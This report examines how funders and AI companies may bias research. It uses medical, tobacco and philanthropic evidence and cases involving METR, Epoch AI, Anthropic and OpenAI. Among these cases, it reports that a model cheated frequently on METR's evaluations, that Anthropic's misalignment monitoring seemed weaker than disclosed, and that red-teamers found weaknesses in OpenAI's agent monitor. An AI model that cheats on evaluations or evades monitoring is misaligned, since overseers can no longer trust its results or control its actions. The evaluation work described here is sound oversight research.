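The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by a product's maker with studies that had other sponsors. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

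Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on how well the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

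Careless methods do not explain the gap. Sponsored studies randomised patients and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, reported an odds ratio of 4.05. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in common outcomes, so the gap between this result and the newer one is smaller than it looks. If half of independent studies favour a product, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that 80 per cent of sponsored studies do, which is 1.6 times the share.

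Both reviews compared different drugs as well as different sponsors. If companies mostly pay for trials of their best products, sponsored studies will have better results even without any bias. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that Effexor's maker paid for, but in only one of three trials that someone else paid for.

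Across all the drugs, a medicine appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when the same medicine was tested against the same alternatives without its maker. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker alternatives to compare them with, so simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials mix several effects.

Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, including Lundh, reviewed 2,725 trials and found less bias (*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, 2023). Overall, commercially funded trials did not report clearly larger benefits than others. But trials whose funder had probably influenced the work exaggerated benefits by about 12 per cent. The reviewers wanted other researchers to confirm this result. If it holds, a funder's control over design, analysis and reporting matters more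 than the money itself.

Readers often cannot tell how much control a funder had. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Only 20 of the 95 trials that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper.

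### How sponsorship works without fraud

A sponsor can influence a field by choosing which questions to fund. In 1954 American tobacco companies promised to support research on smoking and health, and by 1986 their research council had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects and refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The companies did pay for research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Much of the science was good, and the companies cited it in court as proof of their social responsibility.

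The choice of comparison also affects the result. A drug looks better against a weak competitor than a strong one. Similarly, a test of whether an AI system helps novices make a weapon will look more alarming if the comparison group has no internet access than if it can use a search engine. Both results may be accurate, but only the second shows how much the AI system helps beyond what a search engine provides.

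Unpublished results explained most of the difference that Oostrom found. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a drug that is no better than its competitor, and by chance five favour it. If the company publishes those five but only two of the others, five of the seven published trials, or 71 per cent, will favour the drug. An AI safety group could create a similarly misleading impression by testing ten systems for deception and writing up only the two that deceived it.

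Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before it starts, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Sponsored drugs had a smaller advantage after this rule, although other reforms happened around the same time.

Authors can also word the same evidence differently. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and called the evidence "unclear". The gift officially had no conditions. One case cannot show that the money caused the change, but it does show that a small change in wording can help a sponsor.

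Finally, sponsors choose whom to fund. Tobacco lawyers looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, then gave them money and publicity, so nobody had to change their mind. A reviewer who checks one study at a time will probably miss this selection. According to Medical Xpress (2017), no standard tool for assessing bias in drug trials counted industry sponsorship as a risk at the time.

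### Grants to charities, think tanks and universities

US government agencies must invite public comments before finalising most new rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from the foundations of large companies. In the year after a grant, a nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Its comment was also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. The agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment when a recent grantee had also commented.

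The economists compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, so a lasting agreement between the two cannot explain the pattern, but a temporary one might. A company could donate to a nonprofit just when a rule comes up on which they happen to agree, and the nonprofit would then write what it already believed. Bertrand and colleagues think this would still mislead regulators who did not know about the grant, because they would take the nonprofit's support as independent.

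Companies also use gifts to win political favour. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may have political motives. These studies are a better guide to gifts from AI companies than to gifts from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, has no product to protect from regulators.

Nuclear weapons policy is another small field with few sources of money. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed people in the field. They found that effectively all 45 took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and that this money limited intellectual freedom. But because almost every think tank took such money, they had no group without it to compare,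 and their evidence on its effects comes largely from interviews. A study of AI safety charities would have the same problem if nearly all of them depended on Coefficient Giving.

Foundations had offered nuclear analysts an alternative to money from contractors and governments, but several stopped funding the field. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports that the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew because they saw few chances to change policy, and that Hewlett and MacArthur later left because they saw too little measurable progress. MacArthur had been one of only two large foundations in the field. It had not asked anyone to change a conclusion, but its departure probably gave contractors and governments more influence.

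Abdalla and Abdalla examined the computer science departments of four leading universities for academics who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 per cent) had received money directly from large technology companies at some point. The number rose to 32 when they also counted past jobs and support during doctoral or postdoctoral training.

These numbers measure how common the ties were, not whether they affected anyone's work. Across the four departments, 48 of the 83 AI researchers whose funding was known had received company money, also 58 per cent, so the companies do not seem to have favoured people who wrote about ethics. The study did not compare what funded and unfunded academics concluded, or claim that the companies were trying to influence them. In the tobacco case, researchers learned what the companies had intended only after lawsuits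 made their internal documents public.

### Longer grants and riskier research

The terms of a grant can change research even if the funder has no preferred answer. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, typically gave grants of three to five years for a defined project and rarely renewed them if the project failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich nonprofit, chose people rather than projects. It usually appointed them for five years, renewed most of them at least once, and gave those it let go two more years of funding.

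The economists compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the institute's scientists. The institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected, and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they changed topics more. Their advantage took four or five years to appear.

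The scientists had more failures as well as more successes, which suggests that they took bigger risks. However, Howard Hughes did not choose people at random, and its judges may have picked scientists who were already adventurous in ways that could not be seen in the statistics. It also gave its scientists more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar.

Someone on a four-month grant from an AI safety fund has much less time to recover from a failed idea than either group of biologists. If the findings apply, short grants push people towards projects that will produce something before the next application, whatever the funder believes about AI. Longer grants would probably lead to more original work, but donors would have to accept more failures.

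### Separating selection from incentives

Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses. Prosecution experts tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than defence experts do, but this may be because lawyers hire experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether working for one side itself influences experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same case files, and misled some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence.

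The experts who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so selection could not explain the difference. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so about 80 per cent of prosecution scores would be above the average defence score if both followed a normal curve. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not every expert showed the bias. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that in follow-up surveys, many experts knew that experts could favour their own side but did not think they did so themselves.

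Researchers could run the same experiment in AI safety. They could give people identical records of an AI system's behaviour and ask how dangerous it is, after telling each person at random that the client is a worried philanthropist, an AI company or a body with no stake. A common rule of thumb for the sample size is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Each group would need 100 people to detect an effect of 0.4, about half the largest effect in the forensic study. Three groups would take more than a quarter of the 1,100 people who worked full time in the field in September 2025. In such a small community, participants might also find out about the deception.

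A less intrusive study would record applicants' opinions before a funder decides on their proposals, then record them again two years later. The table uses invented average estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

| | Before the decision | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Narrowly rejected applicants | 18% | 20% | +2 points |
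| Similar researchers who never applied | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

Most of the final gap between funded applicants and people who never applied comes from selection, because 12 of the 15 points existed before anyone received money. Being funded accounts for about 3 points, the difference between a rise of 5 and a rise of 2. But that includes both what the funded group learned from its work and any wish to please the donor. The study could also miss part of the incentive effect, because rejected applicants who plan to apply again have a reason to please the same funder. A lottery among equally good proposals would make the funded and rejected groups more alike, but it would not solve either problem.

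FTX's collapse offers another test, because its grantees lost funding for reasons unrelated to their conclusions. If some had been slanting their work to suit the FTX Future Fund, their work should have changed afterward. The comparison would be most useful for people who left the field, since those who stayed mostly had to apply to donors with similar concerns.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

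Unlike a drug company, a philanthropist usually has no product to sell. Donors who hold AI shares are closer to a drug company's position, but they gain from reassuring results. The medical evidence therefore supports the worry that donor-funded research is too lenient more directly than the charge that donors pay for alarming results.

Interests other than money might also affect conclusions. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) includes a study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but with so few guidelines, the result is also consistent with no difference. People who have spent their careers on the dangers of AI may have a similar attachment to their subject, whoever pays them.

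Funders also differ in how much they control the work. A foundation that only funds a study has less influence over the result than a drug company that designs the trial and analyses the data. The foundation's influence is more likely to come from choosing which people and questions to fund. An AI company that decides which systems outside researchers may test, and for how long, has some of the drug company's control even if it pays them nothing.

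A clinical trial also has a defined group of patients, a stated comparison and an outcome that can be registered in advance. Some AI safety experiments could meet similar standards, but a forecast of human extinction can't, and an essay about extinction leaves its author free to choose which considerations to emphasise. The 2020 Cochrane review is a better guide to such work because it covers guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews. Across all four types, authors with financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product as authors without them. For opinion pieces alone the figure was 2.62, but the plausible range was 0.91 to 7.55.

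The ratios from medicine can replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier example, where a reader starts with a 10 per cent estimate that an AI system is dangerous. The table multiplies these ratios by the 30 per cent chance that a researcher with no stake warns about a harmless system, and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Size of bias | Chance of a warning if harmless | Reader's estimate after a warning |
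|---|---|---|
| No stake | 30% | 25% |
| As in the conclusions of sponsored drug and device studies (1.34) | 40% | 21% |
| As in medical opinion pieces (2.62) | 79% | 12% |

A funded researcher's warning deserves nearly as much weight as an independent one if the bias is like that in drug and device studies, but it should hardly change the reader's mind if the bias is as large as the estimate for opinion pieces.

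## What has happened when funded people disagreed with funders or AI companies

Without experiments like these, most of the evidence from inside AI safety and effective altruism comes from individual disputes. Some researchers report that senior colleagues urged them to keep quiet for fear of losing donors. Some groups, however, have publicly attacked an AI company their own donors had invested in.

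### Fear of offending funders

One dispute began with *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a paper on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Cremer and Kemp argued that existing ways of studying this risk were not fit for purpose and might increase the danger. Much of the paper was about the approach they considered by far the most influential in the field, which they called techno-utopian. This approach values the future largely for humanity's potential to spread through space with very advanced technology.

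Carla Zoe Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) that some people had tried to stop publication of her paper with Kemp, largely because they feared it would offend funders who favoured the techno-utopian approach. These people, often senior scholars, said privately that researchers who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding from Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. They withheld names to protect these people's privacy, so outsiders cannot check the account.

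Funders denied it in the replies. One person wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy" and that the paper made some valid points. The head of EA Funds said the organisation was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas in the movement. William MacAskill, one of the movement's leading philosophers, apologised for what the authors had gone through and invited critics to ask him for money.

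Someone about to start work at Open Philanthropy also thought the fear was unfounded. Cremer's institute at Oxford had received a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants and was unlikely to lose them over one paper. Luke Kemp's centre at Cambridge did not appear in the funder's grants database, so it had no grants to lose. Cremer agreed that the senior scholars had given her no convincing evidence, and said her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She objected that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding believed the threat was real and acted on it. If she is right, fear of losing funding can discourage criticism even when the funder welcomes it.

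Some of the opposition may have had little to do with money. One reader thought the paper covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments. The authors replied that they had meant to list open questions rather than settle them. A senior colleague who thinks a paper is weak may also find it easier to blame the funders than to say so.

### Anonymous critics and paid criticism

About ten people in the movement anonymously wrote *Doing EA Better* (2023), a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them had insecure, grant-funded work or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They thought the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate a programme 12 per cent higher, but resisted "deep" criticism of its basic assumptions or prominent figures. They believed deep criticism would drastically reduce a person's chances of a grant.

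Their evidence was indirect. They saw few unorthodox projects get funded, thought grantmakers had very similar backgrounds and opinions, and had watched grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors did not share the movement's values. They also cited Cremer and Kemp's experience, so the two cases are not independent.

When a researcher doubted that the movement was hostile to criticism, the authors answered that there were few examples because fear prevents people from publishing critiques. They offered their own anonymous post as an example. He replied that they could hardly publish anonymously and then use their anonymity as evidence that critics must hide. He also named a young critic of the movement's views on economic growth whom the movement had rewarded generously. The authors could be right about the missing critiques, but their argument means that a lack of examples could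 never count against their claim.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract that the authors posted separately, drew a reply from another critic who had used a pseudonym. This critic suggested that people might use pseudonyms because they rightly fear retaliation, because they wrongly fear it, or because the movement takes anonymous criticism seriously. The critic added that spreading power more widely would not have led them to use their real name. Prominent members of the movement contacted the authors to discuss changes. But the authors, posting under the shared account ConcernedEAs, said they would probably stay anonymous until "costly signals" showed that public criticism was safe.

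In 2022 the movement also paid for criticism of itself, through a contest with prizes for the best critiques. Before FTX collapsed, one entry warned about conflicts of interest and the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won nothing. Judges can reasonably pass over a correct warning if the essay is weak or the warning seems unlikely. But only critics whose arguments the judges like win prizes, and other entrants take the same career risk without being paid.

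### A founder who had to convince one funder

Coordinal Research tried to build a platform for AI systems to carry out safety experiments. Its founder stopped work in early 2026 and wrote in a May postmortem that nonprofits have "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". In 2025 he and a co-founder had worked on applications to four funders without winning a grant, though an investor later led a $125,000 investment. Coefficient Giving then asked about a budget, and the founder requested $1 million for a year. It turned him down in April 2026, citing too little research experience.

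*Who Funds the Watchdogs* used the case to illustrate what concentrated funding is like for the people who depend on it. In his account, the founder gives several other reasons for the failure. He parted from two co-founders in four months, a friend who tried the product could not work out how to use it, and AI companies released similar tools before he was ready. Nothing in the account suggests that Coefficient Giving punished him for an opinion.

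The founder's experience does show how a funder's expectations can affect what applicants say. He thought it was meaningless to estimate how far a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he was too proud to make up the numbers. Looking back, he thought he probably should have made them up. Applicants who draw the same conclusion may submit estimates they don't believe, and grantmakers may not be able to tell.

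### OpenAI's unannounced money

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0 per cent.

In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that Epoch AI had not told the people who wrote the benchmark's problems about the funding. The contractor believed that some people named as authors on the FrontierMath paper had not known either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most assumed that only Epoch AI would use them. Some might have refused to help had they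 known an AI company was paying.

Epoch AI admitted that it had made mistakes. According to The Decoder, it had kept quiet at first because of a non-disclosure agreement. Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and answers for all but 50.

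Epoch AI held back those 50 so it could test models on problems whose answers the developer had not seen, but the set was not ready when OpenAI announced its result. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development.

A test on 50 problems can reveal only a large exaggeration. If a model solves a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish 25 per cent from 2 per cent, but not from 20 per cent.

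OpenAI's money affected what Epoch AI could tell people, and readers had treated FrontierMath as independent when judging the result. Nobody has shown that the money changed the problems or the score. OpenAI was a commercial sponsor with a product to promote, so the case is closer to the drug trials than to a grant from a philanthropist.

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists the date and amount of every donation of at least $70,000, though it may not include payments for commissioned work, such as OpenAI's. It shows about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $451,000 that month. Epoch AI has therefore become more open about its funders, but it depends heavily on one of them.

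### Public criticism of Anthropic

METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's published case that its models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

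Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and explained the differences, so readers can check whether it softened its criticism after dealing with the company. It also promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

METR was harsher in October. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

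METR still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had made them safe. That reason becomes weaker as the models improve. METR also depends on Anthropic for access to unreleased models and private documents, which no law requires the company to provide. If Anthropic restricted that access after the October review, that would be evidence that it was penalizing METR for criticism, although it could have other reasons.

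METR's reviews can also involve people with close ties to the field's largest funder. In October 2025, METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was one of its four authors.

The Center for AI Safety went further than METR. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Six days later, the center reported more than 1,000 signatures in its newsletter.

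*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reported that Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of the center's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023. The center still attacked Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tuna had invested early. But Moskovitz had also called for Anthropic to slow down, so the center's statement was unlikely to offend him. The statement is evidence that charities will sometimes criticize companies their donors have invested in, but it is weaker evidence that they will contradict the donors themselves.

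SaferAI's scores are harder to interpret. The group, whose main funder invested early in Anthropic, has lowered Anthropic's safety score from 2.2 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but these figures show only two. The lower scores might do Anthropic little harm, because it still ranks first of twelve, and a company that wants to look safer than its competitors may care more about its rank than its score.

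### Asking people whether they hold back

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, acknowledged in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that potential grantees often fear losing money if they criticise it, and that it gets little pushback by default. It told staff to ask directly for complaints, to seek out people too powerful to care what Open Philanthropy thinks, and to make some change in response to criticism when possible. It also periodically surveyed grantees, allowing or requiring anonymity, but the article gives no results.

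Even an anonymous survey can miss the most useful criticism. A former grantmaker pointed out that people with a specific complaint often cannot say much without revealing which grant they mean.

*How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing*, a poll on the EA Forum, asked people how much pressure they felt not to publicly express "views which do not conform to those of your manager or organisation". The possible answers were no, mild, moderate, significant and extreme pressure. People could also give their name, employer and manager, but every question was optional.

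The poll had no defined sample because anyone who saw the post could answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers, or 10 per cent, feel strong pressure. If half of them answer and only one in 20 of the others does, 53 per cent of respondents will report strong pressure. If fear keeps all but one in 50 of the pressured workers from answering, and the others answer at the same rate as before, the figure will be about 4 per cent. Because the question was about employers, even a representative sample would reveal little about funders.

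The poll was prompted by an incident at Rethink Priorities, a research charity where Saulius Šimčikas worked on wild animal welfare. In an email to Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he did not think effective altruists should fund many researchers in that field. He later reported that his managers had told him off for it. In this case, the employer discouraged him from telling the funder something it would probably have wanted to know.

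The researcher who ran the poll worked for ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after global disasters, and had publicly expressed views that differed from those of the group and a manager there. The researcher guessed that both would have preferred silence, but felt only mild pressure and had no trouble renewing the contract.

People in the movement also disagree about how common self-censorship is. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* (2023) describes its writer's surprise each time they heard that people held back criticism, sometimes for fear of annoying an important funder. A commenter on *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who, around EA* warned that people who feel free to speak, and who see others doing so, may wrongly conclude that everyone feels free.

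### Why such cases cannot settle the matter

The number of public critics can be the same whether or not a funder would punish them. The next table uses invented numbers for two fields, each with one dominant funder. The first funder tolerates criticism, while everyone knows the second would cut off any critic.

| | Tolerant funder | Punishing funder |
|---|---|---|
| People with a serious objection to the funder | 20 | 100 |
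| Of these, people who depend on its money | 16 | 80 |
| Dependent people who publish their objection | 14 | 0 |
| Other people who publish theirs | 4 | 18 |
| Critiques that outsiders see | 18 | 18 |
| Critics who lose a grant | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders see 18 critiques and no retaliation in both fields. The funder in the first field tolerates criticism, while the funder in the second would punish it but never has to, because the threat deters everyone who depends on its money. The fields differ in how many of the 18 public critics depend on the funder, with 14 in the first and none in the second.

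Most of the known critics of Coefficient Giving had little to lose. Jack Lewars has his own firm, Julian Hazell had left for another funder, and Oliver Habryka had already lost his funding. *Doing EA Better* was written anonymously by people who mostly depended on grants. A former grantmaker noticed the same pattern when Open Philanthropy ran a contest to give money to other funders. The only public criticism this person had seen came from another funder that did not need Open Philanthropy's money.

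Cremer is closer to the missing type of critic, because she signed her criticism while Open Philanthropy was supporting her institute. But her case doesn't show how many others stayed silent. Some people privately thanked her and Kemp for writing what they would not dare to write themselves. They may have feared funders, colleagues or just an unpleasant argument.

Complaints from rejected applicants have a different weakness. Funders turn down most proposals, so some rejected applicants will hold unpopular opinions even if those opinions didn't affect the decision. Open Philanthropy has said that most guesses about why it refused a grant are wrong, but a funder that did reject someone for their views would have reason to say the same.

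### Effects on topics and on conclusions

The evidence that funders influence what people work on is much stronger, partly because it comes from the largest funder. Open Philanthropy reported that when it told grantees an activity might be good, they occasionally came back with a major proposal for it, even when they thought, with good reason, that it was a bad idea. Its staff may have meant only to mention a possibility, so it told them to label such remarks as passing thoughts and defer to the grantee's judgement.

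Donors can also rule topics out, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding several areas in 2024. Habryka thinks the effect went beyond those areas. In a podcast introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that a project then had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, not just good and low-risk. Moskovitz considers that explanation too narrow. Habryka lost funding because of the decisions, though he also knew the organisation well.

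There is less evidence that funders influenced researchers' conclusions. No one in these disputes has produced a message in which a donor asked a researcher to change a finding. METR and the Center for AI Safety published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, and Cremer and Kemp published their paper despite the warnings. But they released version 28, after more than 20 reviewers had commented. An outsider cannot tell which changes Cremer and Kemp made to answer good objections and which they made to avoid giving offence.

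## Which safeguards reduce dependence, and what they cost

Most safeguards reduce one risk of dependence and leave the others in place, and nearly all of them take money or time, or limit freedom. A charity can protect its staff from sudden job losses and still study only what its donors like. If it refuses every gift that might bias its findings, it may run short of money.

### METR's rules on donations

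METR has stricter funding rules than most of the field. Besides refusing money from AI companies, it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*. The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts that an employee asks a donor-advised fund to send.

Elizabeth Barnes, who has served as METR's chief executive, wrote in an earlier appeal that METR would take gifts from employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now bans these gifts entirely, which rules out donations from Anthropic's staff, who may have about $110 billion to give, including the company's match.

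METR has found other donors. Its list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, but the list is incomplete. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than eight times what it spent in 2024. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and a new group with the same rules might not survive its first year.

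The ban also has gaps. It covers a company's employees but not its investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows $548,000 recommended for METR from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. The wording also doesn't clearly cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR counts Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. To close these gaps, METR would have to refuse Tallinn's money and ask each fund where its money came from.

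AI companies also let METR use their models extensively for free, which Barnes listed among METR's conflicting incentives. METR could pay for this use, but that would leave less money for salaries, and Barnes wrote that fundraising already limited how many researchers METR could hire.

### Access that companies can refuse

METR could replace a donor more easily than it could replace OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can test these models without permission, but they cannot see how the developers use AI internally.

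In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

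In the post, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating also made the main result nearly useless. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI evidently did not use its veto to hide embarrassing findings, but nobody knows what it would have done with a finding that the model was too dangerous to release.

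Companies have kept working with METR despite its criticism. On 5 November, METR published another review of an Anthropic risk report, 16 days after its harsh October review, although it may have received the material for both at the same time. Also in October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found new weaknesses.

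Refusing access on principle would make METR more independent but less useful. For its May review of Anthropic, METR used non-public material and noticed that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as negative. A reader with only the published summary would probably have missed that.

An evaluator that holds company secrets must also protect them. Donors pay for METR's security, which includes monitoring its systems for intrusions, taking advice from outside security experts and testing its defences at least once a year (METR, 2026). Attackers still stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

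According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, whether METR takes on a larger role depends partly on whether companies want to give it access. A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would take that decision away from them. But whoever chose the evaluators, probably a government agency, would gain some of the same influence.

### Charging AI companies for the work

Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI asks for-profit AI developers for market rates where practical, because it does not want donors to subsidise private firms. It limits developers' share of its revenue to 10 per cent, so if it raised $9 million from other sources, it could earn at most $1 million from developers. The limit also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf, so a company could not get around it by paying through its foundation.

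FAR.AI keeps the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted that right. It may delay publication while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, but not to protect the developer from competitors. Its agreements can still stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models. Although FAR.AI is paid and METR is not, both give up some freedom to speak in return for access.

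Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive the people overseeing them, thinks evaluators should be paid as they are in older industries. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the result. Beyond this fee, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it. In January 2026, Apollo announced it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

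These rules prevent a client from buying a particular result, but a disappointed client can hire someone else next time. Losing a client matters more to an evaluator that earns much of its income from a few clients. FAR.AI would lose no more than a tenth of its revenue if every AI company dropped it. Apollo's published norms mention no limit on the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies.

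### Disclosure

Publishing the names of funders and clients has few drawbacks and helps readers decide how much to trust a report. Epoch AI was embarrassed by OpenAI's unannounced funding of FrontierMath, and now lists its paying clients and what each one bought. They include Anthropic, the British government, the investment firm Sequoia and xAI, for which Epoch AI evaluated models in 2025.

Universities and government funders have had such rules for longer. MIT's conflict-of-interest policy adds up the pay, sponsored travel and shares a researcher receives from one company, so a large total can't be hidden in several small benefits. It advises researchers to disclose when in doubt. US rules for research funded by the Public Health Service also require disclosure of foreign and domestic financial interests. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*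 describes how RAND trains its staff in those rules and, within 30 days, retrains anyone who breaks them.

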